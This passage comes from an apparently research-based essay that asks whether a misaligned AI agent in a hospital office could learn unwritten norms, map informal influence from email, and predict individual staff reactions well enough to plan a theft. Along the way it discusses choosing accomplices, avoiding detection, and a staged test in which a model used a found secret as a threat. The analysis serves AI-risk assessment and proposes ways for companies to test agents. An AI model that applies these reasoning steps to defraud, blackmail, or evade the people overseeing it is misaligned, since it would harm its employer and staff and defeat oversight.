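Decisions can also be a better guide than written rules. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who disagreed 60% of the time when applying the same written code to identical conditions. Peer review reduced the disagreement, but further rules did not. An AI predicting how an inspection of the hospital's kitchen would go might learn more from the inspectors' past reports than from the code.

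All of this depends on having many recorded decisions of the same kind. Most of the tasks in the preference study had thousands of examples. A hospital's approval log might contain a few hundred signed and refused orders, which could be enough to learn what the finance director usually turns down. The log wouldn't include the reason the head of purchasing avoids one supplier, but an agent that noticed years without an order from that firm could still predict that she would object to buying from it.

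### Whether the unwritten part is shrinking

Office work leaves more of a record than it used to. Colleagues discuss in chat what they might once have settled in a corridor, and software transcribes their meetings. Much of what *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* counts as tacit knowledge, such as remarks in chat threads and recorded calls, is no longer tacit by Collins's definition, because somebody has already put it into words.

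Employers also have a new reason to write down what their staff take for granted. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes 87 packages of instructions that Yahoo deployed so that agents would follow the company's engineering practices. In an anonymous survey of 67 engineers, the average estimate of the time saved was 2.6 hours a week. These savings are self-reported, and Bakal works at Yahoo. The survey also doesn't measure how much the packages left out.

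The instructions companies write for agents may include little about the subjects that matter most to a misaligned AI. Bakal cites a study of 2,303 instruction files in 1,925 code repositories, which found that people specified governance and security constraints in only 14.5% of cases. Other research he cites is mixed on whether such files help. In one study they cut agents' running time by 28%, while in another, badly structured files lowered success rates and raised costs by more than 20%. If the files don't reliably help, employers have less reason to keep writing them.

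Some people say less when more is recorded. For example, teams moved hiring discussions out of the Google agent's view, and one participant compared the agent to "big brother." Li and Zhao expect the same problem with records of failure. Orr's technicians told their repair stories among peers, and they might have told fewer if each story had been recorded with a name and date where a manager could read it before the next appraisal. A company could therefore record more every year while more of its sensitive knowledge went unrecorded. The evidence for this is anecdotal, though, and people may relax as they get used to agents.

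None of these studies measured whether the unwritten part is shrinking. A company could measure this directly by taking a random sample of past decisions, asking the people who made them for their reasons, and checking how many of those reasons appear in any record an agent could open. Repeating this every year would show the trend. Another test would have an agent and an experienced employee predict how the office will handle new cases. If the employee did better, the difference would be due partly to unwritten knowledge and partly to skill. Including a capable newcomer with the same files as the agent would help separate the two.

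Li and Zhao give a formula that could help with such measurements. Suppose each new case has a probability *p* of revealing a consideration that nobody has yet recorded, independently of the other cases. The chance that *T* cases in a row reveal nothing new is then (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *T* cases do reveal nothing new, then with 95% confidence *p* is at most about 3/*T*. After 300 purchases that revealed nothing new, an agent could conclude that the next purchase had less than about a 1% chance of revealing something new.

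The formula works only if the next case is of the same kind as the earlier ones and people report the surprises they find. Li and Zhao warn that a long quiet period may mean that staff have stopped reporting problems. A theft disguised as a purchase is also a different kind of case from a real purchase. An agent that had handled 300 uneventful orders would know a lot about ordinary orders, but it couldn't use the formula to estimate the risk of stealing.

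### What a plan would need

Most unwritten knowledge, such as a baker's way of twisting dough or a nurse's feel for a clamp, would do little to help a dishonest planner carry out a theft. The exceptions mostly concern how people would detect a scheme. Some of this knowledge is relational, meaning people could state it if asked, as the head of purchasing could say whom she would call about an odd order. Some is collective, such as an office's shared sense of what looks normal, which newcomers usually learn by getting something wrong.

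General knowledge would fill some of these gaps, since any model can guess that a large payment to an unknown supplier will raise questions. An AI planning a scheme can also stay close to routine work, where records are plentiful and agents seem able to learn the unwritten rules from past decisions. Lacking unwritten knowledge is therefore probably a weak obstacle to small schemes that resemble daily work, but it would be a much stronger obstacle to a plan that depends on how people react to something unusual. None of the studies described here tested whether an AI can predict such reactions.

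The number of people involved may matter too. In the preference data, written criteria worked best for awards and other selections by editors or judges, and worst for votes by large groups. If offices are similar, an AI could work out one official's habits more easily than a whole department's response to an unusual event. This analogy from prizes and story votes would need testing on real approvals.

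## What email and chat reveal about influence inside an organization

The purchasing agent learned about the finance director's deputy from the times and addresses on messages. Such records may show influence that nobody has described in words. An agent can usually find formal rank in an organization chart or an email signature, so a dishonest planner would gain more from learning about informal influence, such as whose opinion changes a decision or who passes news to whom.

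David Krackhardt's *Assessing the Political Landscape* (1990) suggests that this knowledge is worth having. He asked the 36 employees of a small technology firm who went to whom for advice, then compared each person's picture of the advice network with the links that colleagues themselves reported. Colleagues rated people with a more accurate picture as more powerful, even after accounting for their rank and their own position in the network. Accuracy about friendships had no such link to power. The study covers only one small firm, and the effect may run partly the other way, since powerful people hear more.

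### From messages to a network

Message metadata are enough to draw a network. Each person is a point, and a line joins two people who have written to each other. The analyst has to decide how many messages make a link, whether copying somebody in counts, and how far back to look. A person's degree is the number of people they are linked to. Betweenness measures how often a person lies on the shortest route between two others. For a person *v* it is

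*B*(*v*) = Σ σ(*s*, *t* through *v*) / σ(*s*, *t*)

The sum covers every pair of other people, *s* and *t*. The denominator is the number of shortest routes between them, and the numerator is the number of those routes that pass through *v*. If a pair has two shortest routes and only one passes through *v*, the pair adds a half to the sum.

Suppose three people at the hospital work in purchasing and three in finance. Everyone writes to everyone else in their own team, and only an assistant, who writes to both heads, connects the teams. Each head has three contacts (two colleagues and the assistant), while the assistant has two. The six people in the two teams form 15 pairs. Six of these pairs are within a team and write to each other directly. The other nine can reach each other only through the assistant, so the assistant's betweenness is 9. The head of purchasing lies between each of her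 two staff and four other people (the assistant and the three in finance), so her betweenness is 8, as is the head of finance's.

The heads score higher on degree and the assistant on betweenness. High betweenness means a person could delay, reword or leave out much of what passes between others, but it doesn't show that they ever do. An assistant who only books meeting rooms would score the same.

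### Rank in Enron's mail

Much of the research on rank uses email from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after a massive fraud. The email became public during the investigation. The collection holds about 500,000 messages among roughly 150 employees, according to Georgia Tech's *Email Language Tips Off Work Hierarchy* (2012). Researchers were classifying Enron staff by rank as early as 2004, and the methods listed in *Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy* (Josephs, Peng and Crawford, 2022) include simple counts of the emails people sent and received.

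Agarwal, Omuya and colleagues (2012), in *A Comprehensive Gold Standard for the Enron Organizational Hierarchy*, assembled a much larger list of who outranked whom and used it to compare network position with wording as predictors of rank. Their network method predicted that the person with more contacts was the superior. It did better than the best result that the language-based approach of the time could have achieved, partly because a method based on wording needs plenty of messages between the two people, and many pairs in a hierarchy rarely write to each other. The network method only counts each person's contacts, so it works even for two people who have never written to each other.

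Wording carries some information about rank. Eric Gilbert of Georgia Tech looked for phrases that were more common in Enron messages to a superior than in messages to equals or juniors. "Thought you would" was a strong sign that the recipient outranked the sender, while "let's discuss" was a sign of the opposite. He removed phrases that seemed specific to Enron, and he reduced the effect of the fraud on the results by ignoring messages sent after May 1, 2001, several months before the formal investigation began. Even so, "kitchen" was among the five strongest signs of writing to a superior, which seems unlikely to hold in other organizations, such as a hospital.

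A harder test gives the software only one email thread. *Author Commitment and Social Power* (2018) describes the task, which Prabhakaran and Rambow introduced in 2014. The software must predict which of two people has authority over the other, when the two exchanged at least one message in the thread. Guessing would be right half the time. A system that used only wording reached 68.3%, and one that added other features of the conversation reached 73.0%. This accuracy is useful over many threads, but it would be a poor basis for a risky decision about one person.

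These results concern pairs, and a method can order most pairs correctly while misplacing the people at the top. If the five executives in a firm of 100 wrote few emails, a ranking might put them in the middle but get everyone else right. It would order about 95% of pairs correctly, and nearly all its errors would involve the five people with the most authority. Something similar seems to have happened with Enron. *Network Analysis with the Enron Email Corpus* (2014) ranked employees by several measures of centrality, and only two of the main executives appeared in any top ten. Kenneth Lay, the chairman and chief executive, came fourth on betweenness. Greg Whalley, the president, came eighth on closeness, which measures how few steps separate a person from everyone else. On a measure that gives extra weight to well-connected contacts, most of the top ten were lawyers.

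This could be a failure to find the hierarchy, or a success in finding people who have more influence than their rank suggests. Gilbert gives the example of a chief executive's assistant, who ranks low but has a lot of influence. The Enron data can't show which reading is right, because they include ranks but no independent record of influence.

Even the ranks are uncertain, because nobody has officially confirmed the company's hierarchy, according to *Combining Machine Learning and Social Network Analysis to Reveal the Organizational Structures* (2019). The study relied on job titles in a version of the data that others had processed, merged seven levels into three, and assumed that the structure stayed the same for more than three years.

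Other work has tried to rank people from metadata without needing their true ranks. Creamer, Stolfo and colleagues, in *Discovering Organizational Hierarchy through a Corporate Ranking Algorithm*, combined each Enron employee's number of emails and responses, average response time and several network measures into a single score. They set the weights by principal component analysis, which finds the combination of measures along which people differ most. An agent could do this in a company it had just joined. But that combination need not reflect influence, and might instead separate people who use email heavily from people who prefer the telephone.

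### Other firms have other networks

*Email as Spectroscopy* drew the email network of HP Labs, Hewlett-Packard's research arm, using a method that pulls people who email each other closer together. The method did not use the organization chart, yet the drawing somewhat resembled the real hierarchy.

*Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy* (2023) covers the Internet Engineering Task Force, a largely voluntary body that writes technical standards for the internet. Senior people started a disproportionate share of email threads, and messages tended to flow up the hierarchy more than down. That may reflect a culture in which junior volunteers feel free to speak. An agent that had learned this pattern could mistake managers for subordinates in a company where email mostly carries orders down the hierarchy.

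The largest comparison, *A Large-Scale Comparative Study of Informal Social Networks in Firms* (Jacobs and Watts, 2021), used anonymized data on 1.8 billion messages from 1.4 million users at 65 publicly traded American firms in seven sectors. The firms varied widely on every network characteristic measured. Firm size explained some of the variation, but a firm's network had no clear link to its age, industry or performance. Networks were more centralized in firms whose staff were spread over more places, and size did not account for this. Jacobs and Watts call the results preliminary.

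If a firm's industry predicts so little about its network, then an AI could infer little about a particular hospital's network from general knowledge of how hospitals work. It would have to learn the network on site, which makes access more valuable but also makes it harder to apply what it learns at one hospital to the next. The study compared the overall shape of networks, though, and didn't test whether the same kinds of people, such as assistants or lawyers, hold the central positions from firm to firm. An AI might well be able to generalize about that.

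### Wording, promotion and departure

*Enculturation Trajectories* (Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) examined whether people who write like their colleagues do better. The researchers analyzed 10.24 million internal emails from 601 full-time employees of a mid-sized American technology company between 2009 and 2014. They had the content of the messages as well as the metadata, and personnel records to check against.

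To keep subject matter out of the comparison, they sorted words into 64 categories, mostly matters of style such as pronouns, negations and swearing. For each person and month, they worked out the mix of categories in the messages the person sent (*O*) and in the messages the person received (*I*). They defined cultural fit as

fit = −log JS(*O*, *I*), where JS(*O*, *I*) = ½ KL(*O*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*I*‖*M*)

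Here *M* is the average of the two mixes, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one mix differs from another. JS is 0 when the mixes are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common, so a higher fit means a person writes more like the people they correspond with. At this company, swearing was the most important category.

Ordinary employees with high fit (the 95th percentile) had an estimated 48% chance of becoming managers within three years, 2.7 times the chance of those with low fit (the 5th percentile). Employees with low fit had an estimated 46% chance that the company would ask them to leave within three years, four times the chance of those with median fit. Employees who later resigned at first adapted as well as colleagues who stayed, but around the middle of their time at the company their style began to drift away from that of the people around them.

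An agent with a mailbox could calculate all of this, and so learn who is accepted and who is losing interest, which people rarely write down. But the study describes average patterns among 68 people whom the company asked to leave and 56 who resigned, and the researchers fitted their models to people whose outcomes they already knew. Forecasting who will resign is harder, because many people whose style drifts may stay. If, to use invented figures, 10% of staff resigned in a year, and the drift appeared in 60% of those who resigned and 20% of those who stayed, only a quarter of the people with a drifting style would resign.

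### Who knows what, according to seven language models

The Enron methods mostly counted words and links. A language model can read the messages, and *Can AI Guess What You Know?* (Watanabe and Ishimaru, 2026) tested whether this lets it work out who has which skills. Expertise is not the same as influence, but people go to experts for advice, and advice was what mattered in Krackhardt's firm.

The data came from one group's Slack archive of 27,188 messages, sent by 43 users in 94 channels over seven and a half years. The software gave a model parts of a channel's log and asked it to list skills and technical terms connected with one person. The model marked each term as known, maybe known or unknown to that person, and the software averaged the marks across channels. Afterward, 27 of the users rated their own knowledge of the terms from 0 to 100, without seeing the estimates.

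The best of the seven models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was off by 21 points on average, and half of its estimates were within 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by about 23 points, the two Claude models by 27 and 28, and the three GPT models by about 33. If self-ratings were spread evenly between 0 and 100, someone who always guessed 50 would be off by 25 points on average. The real ratings were probably not spread evenly, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the best models' estimates of individual skills were slightly better than uninformed guesses. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

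One user had written 10,819 messages and another only three. Estimates were poor for people who had written almost nothing, but beyond that, more messages did not systematically reduce the error, even when there were ten times as many. Watanabe and Ishimaru suggest that many messages are greetings, thanks or scheduling, and that much of what people know never comes up in chat. The design may also have contributed, because the software split long logs into pieces and averaged the results by channel. No model assessed all the evidence about a person together, as an agent preparing notes on its colleagues could.

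The self-ratings are also an unreliable standard, since a modest expert and a confident beginner might give themselves the same score. The participants rated only terms that the software had extracted, so a skill that every model missed could not count as an error.

This supports the pessimistic case less than it may seem to. The argument from reading speed depends on an agent learning much more from five years of mail than from six months. In this study, the models learned most of what they could about a person's skills early on. Influence might be different, because a single old exchange could reveal that two people are rivals.

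An agent also has to know how to use what it infers. A more accurate network would not have stopped the Google agent from tagging a vice-president on engineering bugs, because the agent misunderstood what executives do.

### Links that the messages miss

People also influence each other in meetings, on the telephone and at lunch. In *Sensing Informal Networks in Organizations*, Orbach, Demko and colleagues (2015) measured some of this by having staff in a global manufacturer's sales division wear badges that recorded face-to-face contact for eight weeks. Contact between teams did not follow the pattern their functions in the sales process would suggest. Halfway through, the division moved to a redesigned workspace, and employees encouraged to sit flexibly there spent a larger share of their face-to-face time with people outside their team. Staff who sat far apart were less likely to email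 each other.

That last finding is mildly encouraging for anyone trying to infer influence from email. Colleagues at a distance wrote less, whereas they would have written more if email simply replaced conversation. People who talk may therefore often write too, and their email would then show that they are connected, even if it leaves out what they discuss.

A link that leaves no trace can cause a large error in a network measure. Suppose that in the seven-person example, a junior member of purchasing and a junior member of finance have lunch together every week but never write to each other. The table compares the betweenness an agent would calculate from the mail with the true figures.

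| Person | From the mail | With the lunches included |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | 9 | 2 |
| Each head | 8 | 2.5 |
| Each of the two who have lunch | 0 | 4 |
| Each of the other two | 0 | 0 |

The two people who seemed least important are now the best placed to pass news between the teams, and the assistant ranks below both heads. A plan that depended on the assistant being the only channel between purchasing and finance would fail. Degree, the number of contacts a person has, is more stable because the lunches change it by only one for two people. That may be one reason why counting contacts worked well on the Enron data.

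Old links cause the opposite error. If 15% of staff leave each year, only about 44% of the people in the hospital's mail at the start of a five-year period are still there at the end (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). An agent that uses all five years will include links to people who have left. If it uses only the last three months, it will miss rare but important contacts. For example, an auditor who writes once a year, at a random time, has a three in four chance of not appearing. An agent can reduce both errors by checking old links against the current staff list, if it can open the list.

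An agent's view also depends on whose account it uses. Jacobs and Watts used data from an email system that served whole companies, and Srivastava and colleagues had nearly all of one company's internal email. An agent working through the assistant's account would see only two of the eight links in the example, because the assistant never receives the teams' internal messages. Forwarded threads and long lists of copied recipients would reveal some of the others. But in one mailbox, almost every route seems to run through its owner, so the agent would tend to overestimate the influence of the person it works for.

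A company could test how well an agent understands influence among its staff by repeating Krackhardt's procedure. It would ask staff whom they go to for advice, have the agent map the same network using only the access it already has, and compare the two. The test would be closer to what planning requires if the company also chose a few recent decisions that someone unexpectedly blocked and asked the agent, before it learned the outcome, who would object.

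## What digital records reveal about individual people

An agent could know that the finance director gives final approval for large orders and still not know what he would do with one that looked odd. He might sign it, ask a question or call the auditors. For more than a decade, psychologists have studied how much a person's digital records reveal about them, and researchers now run similar tests with language models.

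### From Facebook Likes to personality scores

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied about 58,000 volunteers who had shared their Facebook Likes and filled in questionnaires. According to *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, the researchers recorded which of some 55,000 Likes each person had given, condensed this data to 100 components, and used those to predict people's characteristics. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model could distinguish them about 85% of the time. It was less accurate at predicting matters of degree. Its scores had a correlation of 0.43 with questionnaire scores for openness to experience and only 0.17 for satisfaction with life, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

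*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared a computer's judgments of volunteers' personalities with those of people who knew them. The volunteers rated themselves on the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The computer's estimates, based on the volunteers' Likes, had an average correlation of 0.56 with the self-ratings. Friends and other acquaintances filled in a short questionnaire about the volunteers, and their judgments had an average correlation of 0.49. The computer needed only ten Likes to outperform a typical work colleague, but about 300 to outperform a spouse.

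Reviews that combined many such studies found lower figures. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites two of them. In the one by Azucar and colleagues, correlations ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. The other, by Marengo and Montag (2020), found an average of about 0.3. Income is about as predictable. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) used Likes and status updates to predict the incomes of 2,623 Americans, with a correlation of up to 0.43.

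### What a correlation of 0.56 means

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between people that the prediction accounts for, so a correlation of 0.56 accounts for about 31%. The table gives two other ways to read the correlations, assuming that predictions and true scores follow bell curves. The third column shows how much smaller the typical error is than if the predictor had given everyone the average score. The last column shows how often the predictor would correctly pick the higher scorer of two random people, compared with half the time for a coin toss.

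| Correlation | Variation accounted for | Reduction in typical error | Two people ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 (computer, from Likes) | 31% | 17% | 69% |
| 0.49 (acquaintances) | 24% | 13% | 66% |
| 0.30 (typical of later studies) | 9% | 5% | 60% |
| 0.20 (digital twins, discussed below) | 4% | 2% | 56% |

Even the best of these predictors would be a poor guide to one person's score, and the score itself is only a rough guide to behavior. The psychologist Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) that a trait measured by questionnaire rarely correlates at more than about 0.3 with what people do in a particular situation. If an agent estimated the finance director's conscientiousness with a correlation of 0.56, and conscientiousness predicted whether he checks an odd order with a correlation of 0.3, its estimate would correlate with his checking at only about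 0.17 (0.56 × 0.3), assuming it contained no other information about his checking. That would account for 3% of the variation. Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel in 1979 that traits predict behavior much better when researchers average a person's behavior over many occasions. A planner might therefore forecast how careful the director will be over a year more accurately than what he will do on a particular day.

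### What language models infer from interviews and chats

Early results from language models that read people's words were no better than those from Likes, though words should give the models more to work with. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three models transcripts of interviews in which American adults discussed recent events and emotions. The 518 interviewees with usable scores had also taken a ten-question personality test. For the Big Five traits, the best correlation between a model's estimates and people's own scores was 0.25. Yet one model, run three times on the same material, gave nearly the same scores each time. So an agent that checked its judgment of a colleague by repeating it could mistake consistency for accuracy.

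Longer transcripts didn't solve the problem, as correlations were highest when the model saw about 1,000 tokens of an interview. But a ten-question test, with two questions per trait, is a crude standard. The researchers also used small or openly available models, and newer models have since surpassed them.

Models do better at recognizing which broad groups a person belongs to. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages that an AI filter had flagged for stating things such as the writer's age, gender or religion. Llama 3.3, an openly available model, then guessed each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong guesses and missed cases, it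 scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23.

The errors followed stereotypes. The model tended to take technical questions as a sign that the writer was male or Western, and an interest in current technology as a sign of youth. It classified 165 of the 360 women as men, placed only about half of the Pakistani users in Pakistan, and recognized none of the 59 people aged 45 or over as being in that age group. Average accuracy can therefore mislead anyone planning around a particular person. If the hospital's head of IT were a woman of 58, the model would probably get both her age and gender wrong. A workplace agent could look these facts up, but it might make similar assumptions about things a staff list wouldn't include, such as how cautious she is.

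People also reveal a lot about themselves directly. Before the filtering, 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information. About a quarter of those concerned work or education, and 12% concerned mood, personality or state of mind. One such fact can matter more to a plan than any trait score. In a staged test, for example, a model found a secret in a mailbox and used it as a threat.

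### Simulating a particular person

A more ambitious approach gives a language model a large amount of information about someone and asks it to answer as that person would. Researchers call the result a digital twin. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then took a long social survey and a personality test, and played games with real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, which showed how consistent each person's answers and choices were.

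In the first version of the study, the simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own earlier answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes ranging from sharing misinformation to applying for a job. Across participants, the twins' answers correlated with the real ones at only about 0.20. For twins built only from demographic information, such as age, income and political party, the correlation was 0.15.

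The second measure was how close each answer came to the real one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The full twins scored 0.748, the demographic twins 0.746, and random answers 0.629. The extra information helped the twins rank people a little better, but it barely brought them closer to what a given person said. Suppose two similar people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Their demographic twins might both answer 3, while their full twins might answer 3 and 5. The full twins get the order right, but both kinds of twin are one point off for each person.

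The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the twins tended to answer as if they were better informed and more rational than the people they imitated. Correlations were lower on questions where people want to look good, which is discouraging for a planner who needs to predict how someone would respond to an improper request. Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, but the researchers found no clear improvement with other models, including Gemini 3 Pro.

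Park and colleagues have since rerun their simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, and checked for the distortions that Peng's team had found. Their main results for the social survey were:

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
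| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulation closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's answers as well as they matched their own. The gain reflects knowledge of individuals, because the simulation's answers agreed with the actual person more often than with a simulation that had no personal information (73% against 64%). On personality, Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86, but this is not comparable with the 0.56 for Likes. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team correlated the answers within each person, so a simulation scores well if it reproduces general patterns, such as most people calling themselves more agreeable than anxious. Predictions from demographics alone reached 0.73 on this measure, although their typical error was no smaller than from predicting the average for everyone.

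In the money games, even the simulations given the most information, from interviews and surveys, predicted people's choices no better than guessing the sample average every time. One of these was a trust game, in which a player decides how much money to hand to someone who may or may not return a share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for simulations with interviews and surveys, 0.27 for those with demographics, and 0.28 for the constant guess. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The games are the part of the study closest to what a dishonest planner would need, because players could lose money by trusting the wrong person.

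Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of this kind, and a fourth holds shares in it, though the team collected the data before the company existed.

The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest, because Park's team predicted survey answers from interviews and surveys on related subjects, while Peng's team asked questions unlike anything the twins had seen. In Park's study, the interview included the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about another four in ten.

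### Rare events

The reactions that matter most to a plan may also be rare, and the false alarms that made a drifting writing style a weak sign of resignation become a bigger problem as the event gets rarer. Suppose a group of hospitals employs 10,000 people, 1% of them resign in a given month, and a model flags 80% of those who resign and 10% of those who stay. It would flag 80 people who resign and 990 who stay, so only about 7% of those flagged would resign. A flagged employee is about seven times as likely to resign as the average employee, which could be useful to a personnel department. But anyone who assumed that a flagged person was about to leave would be wrong more than nine times in ten.

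The same arithmetic applies to a misaligned AI looking for an accomplice. If 1% of staff would go along with a fraud and the AI could identify them as accurately as the model identifies resignations, over 90% of the people it approached would be unwilling, and some of them would report the approach. The AI avoids this problem if its plan relies only on how most people react. If 99% of clerks would process a correct-looking invoice without comment, the AI doesn't need to know anything about the individual clerk.

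*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik and colleagues, 2020) shows how hard it is to forecast even fairly common events. It describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which used data from a study that had followed thousands of American children from birth and had nearly 13,000 variables on each family by the time the child was nine. The organizers withheld some of the results from age 15, and 160 teams tried to predict six of them, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best predictions accounted for about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four. They were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

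*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that the three yes-or-no outcomes had rates of 21% for a layoff, 23% for job training and 6% for eviction. A model that predicted no evictions would have been right 94% of the time without identifying anyone who was evicted, so the teams' accuracy had to be judged against a simple baseline.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families in depth to find out why the predictions were so poor. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* reports that some of what shaped these children's lives happened after the last survey the teams could use, and that the surveys had not asked about some other influences. It concludes that these sources of unpredictability may apply broadly. But the challenge is only partly comparable with office work, because the teams had to predict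 six years ahead from occasional questionnaires, while an agent could predict a day ahead from that morning's messages.

### One person's reaction

Weak predictions are valuable to someone who can act on many people at once. An advertiser that reaches a million people and raises the response rate from 1% to 1.5% gains 5,000 customers, and the people it misjudged ignore the advertisement. But a plan that needs the finance director's signature can fail if the AI misjudges him. If the plan also needs his deputy and an auditor to react as expected, and the AI predicts each of the three correctly 73% of the time, all three predictions would be right only about 39% of the time. The 73% comes from the survey results, so it is probably too high for reactions to something unusual.

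An AI with a choice of plans could instead look for people who are easy to predict, but this helps only if it can tell which of its predictions to trust. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, tested this on a month of phone use by 20 people. Their model used what a person had just done and notes on earlier behavior to predict the person's next eight actions, which took about two minutes. Some people were much more predictable than others, with average scores between 0.30 and 0.46 on a scale of 0 to 1. The model's confidence was informative, but most of its surest predictions still missed. Overall, 17% of its predictions closely matched what the person did, compared with 26% among the 10% of cases where it was most confident.

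That is a demanding test, because a person can do almost anything next on a phone, while a finance director reviewing a purchase order has only a few options. The model was also small by 2026 standards. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that an AI watching someone closely could soon predict their every move.

### Continuing contact

All but the last of these studies made predictions from a fixed body of information. An agent that works with the finance director for a year can predict his reply, see what he does, and revise its view of him. Shaikh and colleagues trained their model this way, rewarding predictions that came close to what each person then did. A model trained on two weeks of one person's behavior scored 0.38 on average in the fourth week, compared with 0.27 for the best general model that could look up the person's past actions. A model trained on ten people scored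 only about 0.26 on five others. Most of what it learned was therefore about particular people, and an agent would have to learn it again for each new colleague.

In principle, repeated observation can also overcome the rare-event problem. In the resignation example, a flag is eight times as likely for someone who will resign as for someone who will stay. If the probability of resignation starts at 1%, one flag raises it to about 7%, a second to 39% and a third to 84%. But this works only if each flag rests on independent evidence. A model that reads the same mailbox three times could make the same mistake each time, as the stable but inaccurate personality scores show.

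An agent can also record a confidence level for each guess. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes software that watches what someone does on a computer and writes down statements about that person, each with a confidence score. When a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the software records with certainty that the user is invited, but assigns only 0.4 to the guess that the user needs to buy or rent a suit. An agent that kept such notes on the finance director could use the low scores to identify what it didn't know about him.

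An agent learns from contact mostly about situations that recur, so a year of routine approvals would reveal little about how the director reacts when he suspects a theft. The closest evidence would be how he handles honest mistakes, such as a duplicated invoice or an order sent to the wrong supplier, which happen in every purchasing office. These would show whether he notices irregularities and whom he asks about them, but not what he does once he stops believing the explanation is innocent, which he may not know himself. In Park's study, people changed their answers to about one survey question in five when asked again two weeks later, on subjects far more familiar to them than fraud.

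## How quickly agents learn from what they read

A year of the finance director's approvals helps an agent only if it reads them, remembers what matters and applies it correctly to the next case. Reading has become very easy, but the other two steps remain difficult.

### The price of reading everything

Suppose a hospital group has 1,000 office staff who each send 40 messages on each of 250 working days. That makes 10 million messages a year. At about 130 tokens per message, the total is 1.3 billion tokens, enough to fill a one-million-token context window 1,300 times. At $4 per million input tokens, an agent could read the year's mail once for about $5,200. Prices vary between models, but even at ten times this price it would cost roughly one office salary.

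Reading everything once achieves little, though, because the model's weights stay fixed and the agent loses whatever it hasn't written down when it refills its context window. One day's mail from these 1,000 people would fill the window about five times, so an agent reading Monday's mail in order would no longer have the morning's messages in the window when it reached the evening's. Rereading the full archive would cost $5,200 per question.

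Connecting messages costs more. A clue may depend on two messages sent months apart, which would rarely end up in the same window. To see every pair of messages together at least once, the agent could split the archive into 2,600 blocks of half a million tokens and load two blocks at a time. That would take about 3.4 million windows and cost about $13.5 million.

The agent could summarize instead. To fit a year's summaries into one window, it would have to shrink each million tokens (about 7,700 messages) to about 770 tokens, or a tenth of a token per message. Such a summary might keep the signature limits, but it would probably drop the one line that shows how an auditor follows up a doubtful invoice.

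In practice, an agent therefore reads a small part of the archive, and what it learns depends on how it chooses that part.

### Retrieval, notes and long windows

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on AI systems that keep learning after release, compares today's models with Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. When Claude seems to remember a user, it is looking up notes stored in a separate database.

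Retrieval works in a similar way. Software cuts documents into passages and converts each one into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question too, and returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. In the SAP experiment, the assistant received five passages of about 600 characters each, which total less than a thousand tokens and cost a fraction of a cent. Retrieval works well only when the needed fact resembles the question, which is why it failed on the notebook order.

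Longer context windows reduce the need to choose what an agent reads. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, could take in 2 million tokens at once, or about 25 novels, but that is less than half a day's mail from the 1,000 staff.

The tagged rules in the best-performing SAP setup are part of a larger design by Kirchdorfer and colleagues for a memory that all of a company's agents could share. Each rule, which they call a "process atom", has a name, a reference to its source, and text explaining when it applies, what it requires and why it exists. Tags link it to a department, a process and a type of document. The cost-center atom, for example, applies to every purchase request and requires the agent to reject any without a cost center. Its stated reason is that budget controllers and auditors need to trace spending to a unit.

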